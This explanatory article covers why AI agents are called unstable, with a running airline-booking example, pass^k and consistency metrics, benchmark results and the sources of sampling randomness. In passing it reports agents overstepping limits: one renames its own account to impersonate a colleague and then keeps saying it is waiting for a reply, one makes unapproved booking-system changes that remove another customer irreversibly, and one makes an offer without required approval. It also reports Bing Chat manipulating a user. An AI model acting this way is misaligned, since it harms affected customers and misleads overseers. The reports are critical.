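# Why agentic AI is described as unstable: unpredictable behaviour, probabilistic decisions and limited context

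## What "unstable" means when said of an AI agent

An AI agent is a large language model that works through a task in many steps, calling software tools and reacting to what they return. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and operate ordinary computer programs. Engineers, researchers and security agencies often call these systems unstable or unpredictable, for overlapping reasons. A language model picks its output partly by chance, it can take only a limited amount of text into account, and its behaviour in testing does not reliably predict its behaviour in use. *Reliability*, guidance from the cloud company AWS for people who build agents, covers all three. It warns that model decisions are stochastic (partly random) and that an agent which worked perfectly in testing may behave unpredictably in production, for instance when the space for its working text fills up.

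### One booking change, five runs

An airline might let an agent handle changes to bookings. A customer writes, "Please move my Thursday flight to Friday morning." The language model can only read and produce text, so it needs a harness (some papers call it a scaffold), which is software that builds the model's input, runs its tools and determines when the work is over. The harness sends the model the airline's instructions, a list of tools and the customer's message. The model replies with an action, such as looking up the booking. The harness parses that reply, queries the database and appends the result to the text. The model reads the whole text again and calls tools to look up Friday's flights, then the fare rules. It offers the customer a flight and, when the customer accepts, calls the tool that changes the booking. The harness stops when the model returns a closing message instead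 of an action. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of issue reports about agent software, describes the same loop.

A run is one complete attempt at a task, and its trajectory is the ordered record of everything the agent wrote, did and observed. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at one step. When the agent picks a flight, it can use only information that is in that window or comes from the model's training.

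Now suppose the airline runs the same request five times with the same model, instructions and database. Four runs end with the right flight and fee. On the fifth, the agent skips the fare rules and charges a fee the customer does not owe, but its closing message is as courteous as in the other four.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on a simulated customer service desk that handles refunds and booking changes. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach of the rules it checked. The paper illustrates the problem with a hypothetical agent that approves a refund request on three of five attempts and denies the identical request on the other two.

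Some notation shows where the fifth run can diverge from the first four. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey by Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), describes the loop as follows. At each step the world is in some state *S*, which here consists of the actual bookings, prices and rules. The agent receives only an observation *O*, which is a part of *S*, and merges it into a memory *M*. The model then draws a plan *Z* from a probability distribution P(*Z* | *M*, *O*), so the chance of each plan depends on the memory and the observation. It draws an action *A* from a second distribution, which depends on *Z* and *M*. The action changes the world, and the next observation comes from the changed world.

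Two runs of an agent that start from the same point have the same probability of choosing each plan, but they may choose different ones. If one run takes an unusual action, it also receives different observations from then on, so the two runs can diverge further even if neither takes another unlikely action.

### The senses of the word

In everyday speech, an unstable structure is prone to collapse, and an unstable person has an erratic temper. Programmers call software unstable when it crashes often or when its developers are still changing it. Control theory, the mathematics behind thermostats and autopilots, uses a stricter definition, in which a system is unstable if a small disturbance grows instead of dying out.

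People who study agents usually mean something different by "unstable". Arunkumar and colleagues define stability as a system's variance over repeated runs and its resilience to minor perturbations. The booking agent fails on variance. It would also fail on resilience if it understood "Friday morning" but booked the wrong date for "Friday AM" (the phrases are from Rabanser and colleagues). These faults are separate, since an agent could book the right date for one phrase every time and the wrong date for the other every time. The definition doesn't specify how much variance makes an agent unstable.

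Recent research uses the word in roughly this sense. *BuildBench* (2025), a test in which agents compile open-source software, describes instability in agentic frameworks as "a well-recognized issue". Its own agent, run three times on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had a success rate of 53.0%, plus or minus 6.8 points. The paper attributes the variation to the agent consulting different documentation on different runs, which led to different build recipes, and to random differences in the model's output that compounded over many turns. Three runs on an old model are weak evidence about present agents. The figure may also understate the instability a user would notice, because an average over many software projects can hold fairly steady while individual projects flip between success and failure.

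*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) treats "behavioral instability" as a central concern for systems in which several agents interact. It examines how erratically the play of paired small models changes from one round to the next in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other although both do better by cooperating. A related paper, *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), traces instability to random sampling, computation that does not repeat exactly, training and system design, and the wording of prompts. It studies whether an agent keeps to one policy within a single long interaction, regardless of whether the policy is good, so an agent that betrays its partner in all ten rounds is stable in this sense.

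Government agencies use the word a little differently. In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It applies "instability" to groups of agents, whose interactions can evolve towards risky outcomes, and warns in the same passage that chains of tool calls can amplify minor errors into major ones. This is close to the control theorist's meaning. The agencies also warn of unpredictable behaviour, meaning behaviour that even a system's makers did not foresee. Such behaviour may be entirely repeatable, so this is different from variance. The British agency does raise the role of chance elsewhere, cautioning that what agents do may depend on outputs that are probabilistic and not fully predetermined, as UK Defence Journal's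 *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour* reports.

*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies the problems that practitioners reported with such software. One type is "inconsistent or unstable outputs" when the prompt, model and configuration stay the same. The paper's example is a user who complained that CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, did not deliver the same output as ChatGPT for the same prompt and model. Strictly, this does not fit the definition. CrewAI and ChatGPT wrap the model in different harnesses, so the model probably received different input even though the user typed the same words. Differences between harnesses can easily be mistaken for instability in the model. Output problems of every type made up only 3.1% of the problems in the study's classification, although developers may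 not report a result that comes out right on the second try.

### Bing Chat, 2023

The everyday and technical meanings of "unstable" came closest in early 2023, when Microsoft launched a preview of Bing Chat, a chatbot attached to its search engine. Users and journalists found that its persona drifted in long conversations. Its replies expressed emotional attachment to users, described desires of its own, and at times turned argumentative or hostile. In one widely publicised transcript, it urged a user to leave his spouse, claiming that the marriage was unhappy. It also invented facts and sources, and repeated them when corrected. In February 2023, Microsoft responded by capping conversations at five replies per session.

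Rabanser and colleagues classify the episode as "long-horizon instability". They explain it as a control theorist would, with small errors compounding over a long exchange until they become large ones. Unlike in most cases, a newspaper reader and an engineer who called this chatbot unstable meant nearly the same thing.

They add that consistency metrics would have caught the problem, but this is doubtful if consistency means comparing repeated runs, because a chatbot that turned hostile at the same point in every conversation would score very well. Bing Chat's behaviour drifted within a single conversation, which is closer to the persistence that *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* measures. Bing Chat was also mainly a conversational system and is now several generations old, so it is weak evidence about agents today, though it explains some of the connotations of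 "unstable".

### Failing calmly

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged into the chat as an administrator, and it opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent a different colleague the question, addressed to Alex. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

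Nothing crashed, and no message would have seemed erratic to a supervisor. A person this lost would probably have shown some sign of it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes language models as unreliable in ways unlike humans. They fabricate answers, lose track over long contexts, react to small changes of wording and frequently misstate their confidence. The chat run does not show instability in the sense of variance, because it is a single trajectory. Only repeating it could show whether the agent does this always or once in fifty attempts.

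Wang and colleagues use this example to apply three terms from the older field of dependable computing. A *fault* is a possible cause, here the decision to rename an account instead of searching the staff directory. An *error* is a deviation in the system's state, such as the agent's false belief that it had asked Alex. A *failure* is a departure from what the system was supposed to deliver, here the missing repository and server. An error need not end in failure. If an agent sends a malformed tool call, sees that it was rejected and corrects it, the run contains an error but may still succeed. An unauthorised disclosure of data is a failure even if the final answer is good.

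For the booking agent, skipping the fare rules is the fault, the wrong fee in its working text is the error, and the charge to the customer is the failure. The airline's five-run test records only the failure, so it would not show whether the agent also skipped the fare rules on any of the successful runs and happened to get the fee right.

### Why the engineers' definition fits badly

Reliability engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system will do its job without failing, over a stated length of time and under stated operating conditions. To apply this definition, an engineer must know what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face and how often (the operational profile), and under which conditions it is meant to be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues argue that all three are currently ill-defined for agents.

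An agent can fail by reaching the correct outcome by an unsafe route, or by producing something that looks acceptable but breaks a constraint nobody wrote down. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes to the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it. A test that checked only for a booked class would record a success, though the gym and the other customer would probably not consider it one.

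An agent's operational profile is open-ended because it may encounter web pages, tools and requests that its designers did not list. Without a fixed distribution of demands, no overall failure rate can be calculated. The operating conditions are not fixed either, because agents are partly random and the software, data and users around them keep changing. A promise of reliability that held in March may therefore depend on conditions that no longer exist in June.

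How much this matters surely depends on the job. An airline agent with a few tools and one database comes much closer to a fixed profile than a general assistant working on the web, and the airline could count its failures per thousand requests once it had defined a failure. Rabanser and colleagues offer their own measures as a working substitute while the formal theory develops, and do not want to abandon the classical definition. They point out that software reliability engineering also began with people counting defects.

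### Four questions in place of one

Their substitute breaks reliability into questions also asked in aviation, nuclear power, car making and other fields where failures can kill people. Asking these questions separately helps show which problem someone means when they call an agent unstable.

*Consistency* is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions, including its results, the steps it takes and the resources it uses. In one example from Rabanser and colleagues, a data analysis agent uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on the next. *Robustness* is whether performance holds up when the task stays the same but the wording, tools or surroundings change. Testers have to separate robustness from consistency, and *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) does so by examining only the variation across identical requests. *Predictability* is whether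 anyone can tell when the agent is likely to fail, especially from the confidence it expresses. *Severity* is how much damage a failure does. Rabanser and colleagues call this safety, in a deliberately narrow sense, and leave it out of their overall score because an average would hide rare disasters.

None of these can be determined from the share of tasks an agent gets right alone. Two agents may both succeed 60% of the time, but if one always succeeds on the same tasks and always fails on the rest, its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. That isn't possible if the other has a 60% chance of success on every task. Agents with the same accuracy can also differ in how severe their failures are. Of two file-management agents with 80% accuracy, one might occasionally misname a folder while the other permanently deletes shared documents. *New Paper*, a blog post on the same research, distinguishes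 accuracy, which concerns how often an agent fails, from reliability, which concerns the nature of its failures.

A higher score is not always better, either, because an agent can be consistent and still be wrong every time. An agent that helps people brainstorm should come up with different ideas on different days, and an agent that varies its route may get round obstacles that stop a more rigid one.

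Researchers disagree about how far inconsistency is a problem of its own. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) proposes that many agent failures are "reliability failures, not capability failures". Its evidence includes 515 pairings of a model with a task in which some runs succeeded and others failed. The model and the task are the same across these runs, so neither can explain why one worked and another did not. The paper concludes that these cases call for tighter constraints on the agent during a run, not a better model. That conclusion goes a little too far, because a better model might well succeed on all five runs of a task where the current one succeeds on three, and greater capability would then have fixed a reliability failure.

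### Two kinds of limited context

The complaint that agents have limited context also covers two different problems. The first is that tool results and messages pile up over a long run until they no longer fit in the context window, and the harness has to drop the older parts or replace them with a summary, a step called compaction. In the survey's notation, a fact that was in the observation *O* has since been lost from the memory *M*. This may be why an agent books a seat that cannot take a wheelchair when the customer mentioned one at the start of a long exchange. AWS's warning about context windows filling up refers to this problem.

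The other problem is that the agent lacks facts nobody gave it, the parts of *S* that never reached *O*. For example, the customer has a meeting at ten on Friday but did not think to mention it, and the airline has told its staff by email that it is waiving change fees this week because of a storm. A larger context window would not supply either fact.

*How to Build Reliable AI Agents*, by engineers at the software company Salesforce, describes an attempt to build an agent that would generate infrastructure changes across thousands of services. Processor settings could appear in several places with conflicting values, and even experienced engineers often had to investigate to find out which one governed the running system. The team tried prompts, then larger prompts, then several agents, and none of these solved the problem. This is one company's account of its own project, but the reasoning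 does not depend on the details. If no text establishes a fact, an agent cannot learn it by being given room for more text.

Missing facts are hard to avoid because people want agents to handle tasks without being told every detail. Spelling out every relevant fact about a flight change could take as much work as making the change. The five countries' guidance says that agentic systems differ from earlier ones partly in being able to accomplish underspecified objectives, but it also lists ambiguous or poorly defined tasks as a cause of behaviour that deviates from expectations.

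Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction when they trace failed runs to their origins. In a specification fault, the brief was defective from the start and the agent could not have known. In an integration fault, the information was in the agent's input but the agent misread or dropped it, so limited context was not the cause. Of 95 failed runs, 13 went wrong in the phase that sets the goal, constraints and permissions, 10 in the phase where the agent takes in results, and 58 in planning or carrying out the work. The counts are rough because a language model, Claude, annotated the runs. They probably also understate the problem of missing facts, because most of the runs came from benchmark questions, which are designed to be answerable as they stand, whereas requests from airline customers may not be.

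## Measuring whether an agent succeeds every time

The airline's booking agent handled four out of five runs correctly. That is enough if a clerk checks each result and can run the agent again, but an agent that deals with customers on its own has to be right every time, because each run changes somebody's booking.

Researchers have a measure for each situation. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* runs of a task succeeds, which matters to the airline with a clerk. *pass^k* is the probability that all *k* runs succeed, which matters to the airline without one. For a single run, both equal the success rate. As *k* grows, *pass@k* never falls and *pass^k* never rises.

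A tester who runs a task *m* times and counts *c* successes can estimate both by considering every possible group of *k* runs among the *m*:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items out of *a*, and it is zero when *b* is larger than *a*. The pass^k formula gives the share of groups that contain only successes. The pass@k formula gives one minus the share that contain only failures. The booking agent's five runs form ten pairs, six of which leave out the failed run, so pass^2 is 0.6. Every pair includes a success, so pass@2 is 1. The only group of five includes the failure, so pass^5 is 0. Testers then average each measure over all the tasks.

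Raising the success rate to the power *k* is simpler (0.8² = 0.64 for two runs), but with few runs it overestimates pass^k on average. Counting groups avoids this bias, though the estimate is still noisy. When *k* equals *m*, a single task can score only 0 or 1, so one failed run can lower its score from 1 to 0. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives exactly how much both estimates vary from sample to sample and relates this to the uncertainty in averages over many tasks.

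### Two agents that both average 80%

Rabanser and colleagues use a third measure, *outcome consistency*, which is how consistently repeated runs of a task end the same way, whether they succeed or fail. If *p* is the share of runs of a task that succeed, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time.

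Two agents might each attempt the same ten tasks many times. The first always solves the same eight and fails the other two, while the second has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at every task.

| | Always solves the same 8 of 10 | Solves every task 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

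The erratic agent looks almost perfect on pass@5. These two agents are the extreme cases. Any agent that averages 80% has a pass^5 between 0.33 and 0.80, depending on how unevenly its successes are spread across the tasks.

Real agents fall in between. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) had 12 models work through 73 aircraft emergencies in a simulated cockpit, three times each. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded on 59.4% of runs and Qwen3.7-Max on 58.9%, but Gemini succeeded in all three runs (pass^3) for only 42.5% of emergencies, compared with 50.7% for Qwen. Gemini was therefore clearly less repeatable, despite its slightly better average. Across all 876 model-task pairs, 30.6% had both successes and failures. The failures were often lapses, in which a model left out a required step that it carried out in another run of the same emergency. For ten of the 12 models, this was true of more than half the steps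 omitted in failed runs.

### Failure after a string of successes

People who call an agent unstable often mean that it did a job 20 times and then failed, although nothing had changed. This can happen by chance. An agent that succeeds on 95% of runs has a 0.95^20 ≈ 36% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row, and it is still as likely to fail on the 21st run as it was on the first.

A company whose agent has succeeded in all 20 of its test runs can calculate how high the failure rate might still be. The upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the failure rate *f* at which 20 straight successes would have only a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − *f*)^20 = 0.05 gives *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%, which is roughly one run in seven. After only five straight successes, the limit is about 45%. Getting it below 1% takes 299 successful runs without a failure, and getting it below 0.1% takes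 about 3,000.

The arithmetic assumes that runs are independent and that each has the same chance of success. If the 20 runs were 20 different requests, they must be a fair sample of the requests the agent will meet later. The grading must be right, and the company must have fixed the number of runs beforehand, because testing until a good streak appears makes the agent look more reliable than it is. In practice these conditions often fail. If the supplier updates the model after the 15th run, only the last five runs are evidence about the updated agent. If the agent tends to fail when the fare database is slow, 20 runs on a quiet afternoon reveal little about how it will perform on a busy Monday morning.

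### τ-bench, 2024

Scoring agents on whether they succeed every time is fairly recent. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, credits pass@k to a 2021 code-generation paper by Chen and colleagues, and pass^k to τ-bench, published by Yao and colleagues in 2024. Models have changed so much since then that τ-bench's original scores are out of date, but researchers still use its tasks.

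In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop, with a history and a goal such as moving to an earlier flight. The agent has tools for reading and changing the company's database, and a written policy to follow. A run succeeds only if the database ends up in the one correct state. Cuadron and colleagues later found that 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors, such as a wrong answer key or an ambiguous instruction. These can distort a consistency score in either direction. If the key is wrong, an agent that is right every time is scored as failing every time, and an ambiguous instruction may have two reasonable readings.

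### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University kept the 26 sound airline tasks and added GAIA, a set of 165 questions that most people find easy but that take an agent several steps of browsing, reading files or running code. GAIA counts an answer as correct only if it matches a short reference answer, ignoring formatting. The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and were released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). Within each benchmark, every agent used the same harness and ran each task five times.

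The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it. Temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one. At zero it should always pick the most likely token, so any remaining variation had to have another cause. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do not offer this setting and ran at their defaults. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that agents in ordinary use, with a higher temperature, may be less reliable than their results suggest. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, broke tools and changed data formats. The agents also rated their own confidence.

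**Outcomes.** According to the paper, outcome consistency is low across all models, and the newest ones do not reliably improve on it. Current scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online table that averages over both benchmarks, run from 0.55 to 0.87. With five runs per task, a task with mixed results can score only 0.36 or 0.04, so an average of 0.87 means that between 14% and 20% of tasks had mixed results. At 0.55, the share was between 47% and 70%.

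"Low" therefore seems too sweeping a description. The four most accurate agents, which succeed 75% to 80% of the time, have outcome scores of 0.81 to 0.87, and most of the others score near 0.7. The least accurate agent in the table succeeds only 16.7% of the time but still scores 0.80, because failing nearly every time counts as consistent. Using five runs also inflates every agent's score a little. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0, but it would score 0.2 on average because five runs cannot split evenly.

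Older figures from the same project are not comparable with these. *New Paper* reported a range of 30% to 75% for an earlier set of 14 models, using a formula that contained a statistical error. The formula gave zero to any task with even one deviating run, so an agent that solved a task four times out of five scored the same as one that solved it three times. Readers spotted the mistake and the Princeton group corrected it. The group also closed several loopholes that let agents look up GAIA's answers, including an accessible file that contained the answer key.

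Two runs can reach the same result through different steps. Rabanser and colleagues compared these steps in two ways. The first compares how often each type of action occurs in each run, ignoring order. The second counts how many actions must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one run's list of actions into another's. All 15 agents on the tracker score higher when order is ignored (0.77 to 0.90) than when it counts (0.58 to 0.78). Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when" and interpret it as a weakness in planning.

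That reading is open to doubt. Two runs with identical sequences must use the same mix of actions, but two runs with the same mix can order the actions differently, so any agent that doesn't act identically every time will tend to show some gap. Many reorderings are also harmless. A customer isn't affected by whether the booking agent looks up the fare rules before or after Friday's flights, as long as it does both before it charges a fee. The variation does matter to an auditor who has to check that the agent followed a procedure.

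**Resource use.** The researchers measured how much money, time and the number of model calls varied when an agent repeated a task. They divided the standard deviation across runs by the average and converted the result to a score on which 1 means no variation. The tracker's scores for resources are 0.68 to 0.81, which means the standard deviation was roughly a fifth to two fifths of the average. The variation was larger on GAIA, where agents have to navigate the open web, and for most models it grew with task difficulty. An airline could tolerate this variation more easily than wrong fees, but its monthly bill would be hard to predict.

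Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model knows more ways to solve a problem, so its approach can vary more. This is a plausible explanation for variation in the steps. For outcomes, weaker models may instead be getting credit for consistency on tasks they never solve, like the agent with 16.7% accuracy.

According to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both released in April 2026, were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency score, which includes steps and cost, of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. The tracker has no models released after May 2026, so evidence on current agents has to come from other tests.

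### Repeating longer professional tasks

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (October 2026), Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues asked whether a benchmark's recorded scores can be trusted. One of their checks is to run the task again. They took 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a collection of long professional tasks that a script grades as pass, partial or fail, and ran each one five times with each of five models. They discarded runs in which the equipment failed, and counted a task as varied if its runs did not all get the same grade.

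The share of tasks with varied results was 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With only 50 tasks, the uncertainty ranges are wide, about 10% to 31% for Sol and 33% to 60% for Sonnet, but they do not overlap. Since both models were tested on the same tasks under the same conditions, part of the instability must come from the model, not the tasks.

A separate campaign ran 87 tasks five times each with Sonnet 4.6 alone. Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 all five times. A benchmark that ran each task once could have recorded any of the 24 as a success, without showing which 12 Sonnet could pass every time.

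In this larger campaign, 25.3% of Sonnet's 87 tasks varied, compared with 46% of the 50 tasks in the smaller one, even though the 50 were randomly selected from the 87 and the configuration was the same. At the larger campaign's rate, about 13 of the 50 tasks should have varied, but 23 did. Sediqin and colleagues report both results and say that a verdict from five runs is itself only a sample. The 46% figure should therefore not be read as a fixed property of Sonnet 4.6.

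Counting passes and failures can also hide instability. In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents operate real business software through a web browser. The tasks often took more than a hundred steps, and agents earned points for each part they completed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted one task, handling a staff grievance, three times and earned 0, 6 and 19 of the 28 available points. The researchers reset the software to an identical starting state between runs, so the software did not cause the difference. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10.

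Shi and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate a point, so the cases do not show how common such swings are. Over the whole benchmark, taking the best of three runs instead of a single run raised scores by about eight percentage points for the four models tested this way. The grievance case does show that outcome consistency can miss these swings. None of the three runs completed the task, so a pass-or-fail grader would record three failures and give the agent a perfect consistency score of 1. On the expense claim, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 all three times, so a perfect consistency score would be accurate.

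### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues themselves raise the objection that measuring consistency separately from accuracy might be a waste of effort. An agent that always succeeds is consistent by definition, so if models keep improving, gains in accuracy might be enough to make agents consistent.

An agent with 80% accuracy can have a pass^5, the chance of succeeding on all five runs of a task, anywhere from 0.33 to 0.80, so it is useful to measure pass^5 separately. At 99% accuracy the range is only 0.95 to 0.99, and a separate measurement adds little. Over 20 runs, however, the range at 99% accuracy is still 0.82 to 0.99.

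Rabanser and colleagues reply that the argument holds only as accuracy approaches 100%. Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues expect this to continue for the foreseeable future. Below that level, they argue, two agents with the same accuracy can differ in how predictable their failures are.

Tests from the second half of 2026 cover models that the Princeton study did not. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a simulated working day in an office where other language models played the colleagues. The technical work is easy, and the hard part is knowing what the agent may decide, promise or disclose. In one task, the agent schedules programmes for a television station and must not offer an advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager agrees. OpenAI's GPT-6.2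 Astra, the best agent in the test, passed this task once in three attempts. It made the offer without approval in the other two, then tried to withdraw it in one of them.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 customer service and office support tasks, including booking changes, 20 times each on 18 models. The table shows some results from both tests alongside the two models from the cockpit test.

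| Test | Model | Runs per task | Average success | Success on every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barres and colleagues, November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 3 | 68.2% | 50.0% |
| Li and colleagues, August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Li and colleagues, August 2026 | Kimi K3 | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Li and colleagues, August 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| *AeroCopilotBench*, August 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | 3 | 58.9% | 50.7% |
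| *AeroCopilotBench*, August 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3 | 59.4% | 42.5% |

Consistency still needs to be measured separately from accuracy. Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi K3 by nine points on average success but by thirty on success in all 20 runs. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time. A company that chose between these models by their average scores would badly underestimate how much they differ in consistency.

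More encouragingly, Opus 5 solved nearly half the tasks 20 times running, so its failures must be concentrated in the rest. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have solved practically none of them 20 times running.

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra probably overstates how erratic it would be on ordinary office work. Barres and colleagues accepted a task only if at least one of four strong models had failed it at least once, which removes the tasks that every agent finds easy. The simulated colleagues also choose most of their own words and, like real colleagues, don't repeat themselves exactly, so some of the variation between runs comes from the office and not from the agent.

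There is good evidence that capability improves consistency. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) had agents diagnose failures in software systems, with three attempts per case. Replacing a model called Luna with the stronger Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points. The share solved on some attempts but not others fell from between 32% and 36% to 7% or 8%. The paper concludes that "a stronger model mainly buys reliability", which is nearly the opposite of the Princeton finding.

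The two findings can both be right. As models improve, an agent may go from never solving a given task, to solving it sometimes, to always solving it. The first step makes the agent less consistent, even though it has improved, and the second makes it more consistent. Which effect is larger depends on how hard the test is for the models being tested.

Results from Sediqin and colleagues for newer models loosely fit this account. On Agents' Last Exam, the share of tasks with varying outcomes rose from 22% with Claude Opus 5 to 38% with Opus 5.5. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a computer's command line, it fell from 36% to 27% between the same models. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. Claude Fable 5.1, also tested on Terminal-Bench, passed 43 of 66 tasks on the run that counted, but it failed 21 of those 43 at least once in five runs.

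The gap persists even near the top of the scale. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on 17 programming tasks from engineering simulation. At least one of three attempts succeeded 96.5% of the time (pass@3), but all three succeeded only 77.1% of the time (pass^3).

The Princeton reply's point about ever harder benchmarks is less convincing. It explains why researchers will always have inconsistent agents to study, but an airline's booking changes do not get harder when models improve. A company with a fixed job needs to know whether agents will become dependable enough to do it. *New Paper* puts the threshold for unsupervised, high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy and expresses doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. The paper acknowledges that agents would reach full reliability within three years if the current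 trend continued in a straight line, but it expects each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before.

These studies used too few runs to confirm such a level for a particular task. To show a success rate of 99.9% at 95% confidence, a company would need about 3,000 runs of its booking task without a failure, and about 300,000 to show 99.999%. The model, harness and kind of request would have to stay the same throughout.

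## Where the randomness comes from

The airline's booking agent skipped the fare rules on one run in five, although its model, instructions and database had not changed. A language model's output can vary like this for two reasons. The software that runs the model deliberately draws tokens at random, and rounding errors in the arithmetic can change a token even without a random draw. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two because an operator can switch off the random draws but not the rounding errors.

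### From scores to an action

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, *z*. A small program called the sampler converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores and gives the most likely token a larger share of the probability.

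Suppose the booking agent has just received the list of Friday's flights and only three next tokens are plausible. "Check" begins a call to the fare-rules tool, "offer" begins a message to the customer, and "search" begins another search for flights.

| Next token | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| check | 4 | 84.4% | 98.0% |
| offer | 2 | 11.4% | 1.8% |
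| search | 1 | 4.2% | 0.2% |

The sampler then draws a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.844 produces "check", one between 0.844 and 0.958 produces "offer", and anything higher produces "search". The agent would go straight to an offer on about one run in nine at temperature 1, and about one in 56 at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the sampler takes the token with the highest score instead.

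"Probabilistic decision" means only that the model computes a distribution and one draw from it becomes an action. Apart from rounding, the same text always produces the same distribution, so chance enters only at the draw. The 84.4% is the probability of drawing "check", not the probability that checking the rules is the right thing to do, and the model has not weighed the consequences of skipping them. The harness receives only the chosen token, so if that token is "offer", the agent's working text does not show that "check" was seven times as likely.

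An action usually consists of many tokens, so a small chance of variation in each token becomes a larger chance of variation in the whole action. If each token in a 30-token tool call has a 99% chance of being the same on a second run, the whole call has a 74% chance (0.99^30), though many of the variants would do the same job.

A computer generates the draws from a starting number, called the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence of draws, so they are not strictly random. In practice, however, neither fixing the seed nor setting the temperature to zero is enough to make every run identical.

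### Why temperature zero does not give identical runs

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of significant digits and round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three digits, adding 1,000, 4, 4 and 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 at each step. Adding them in pairs gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. The exact sum is 1,012. Language models do a great many such additions, often in a 16-bit format called bfloat16 that keeps fewer than three decimal digits.

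The order changes because servers process many users' requests together, in batches whose size varies with traffic. Kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, divide the work differently for different batch sizes. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that adds rows of four numbers. When the batch has one row, two processors share it and compute (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). When the batch has four rows, each processor takes whole rows and adds the numbers from left to right. If the row were 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, with rounding after each addition, the total would be 1,010 in the small batch and 1,000 in the large one.

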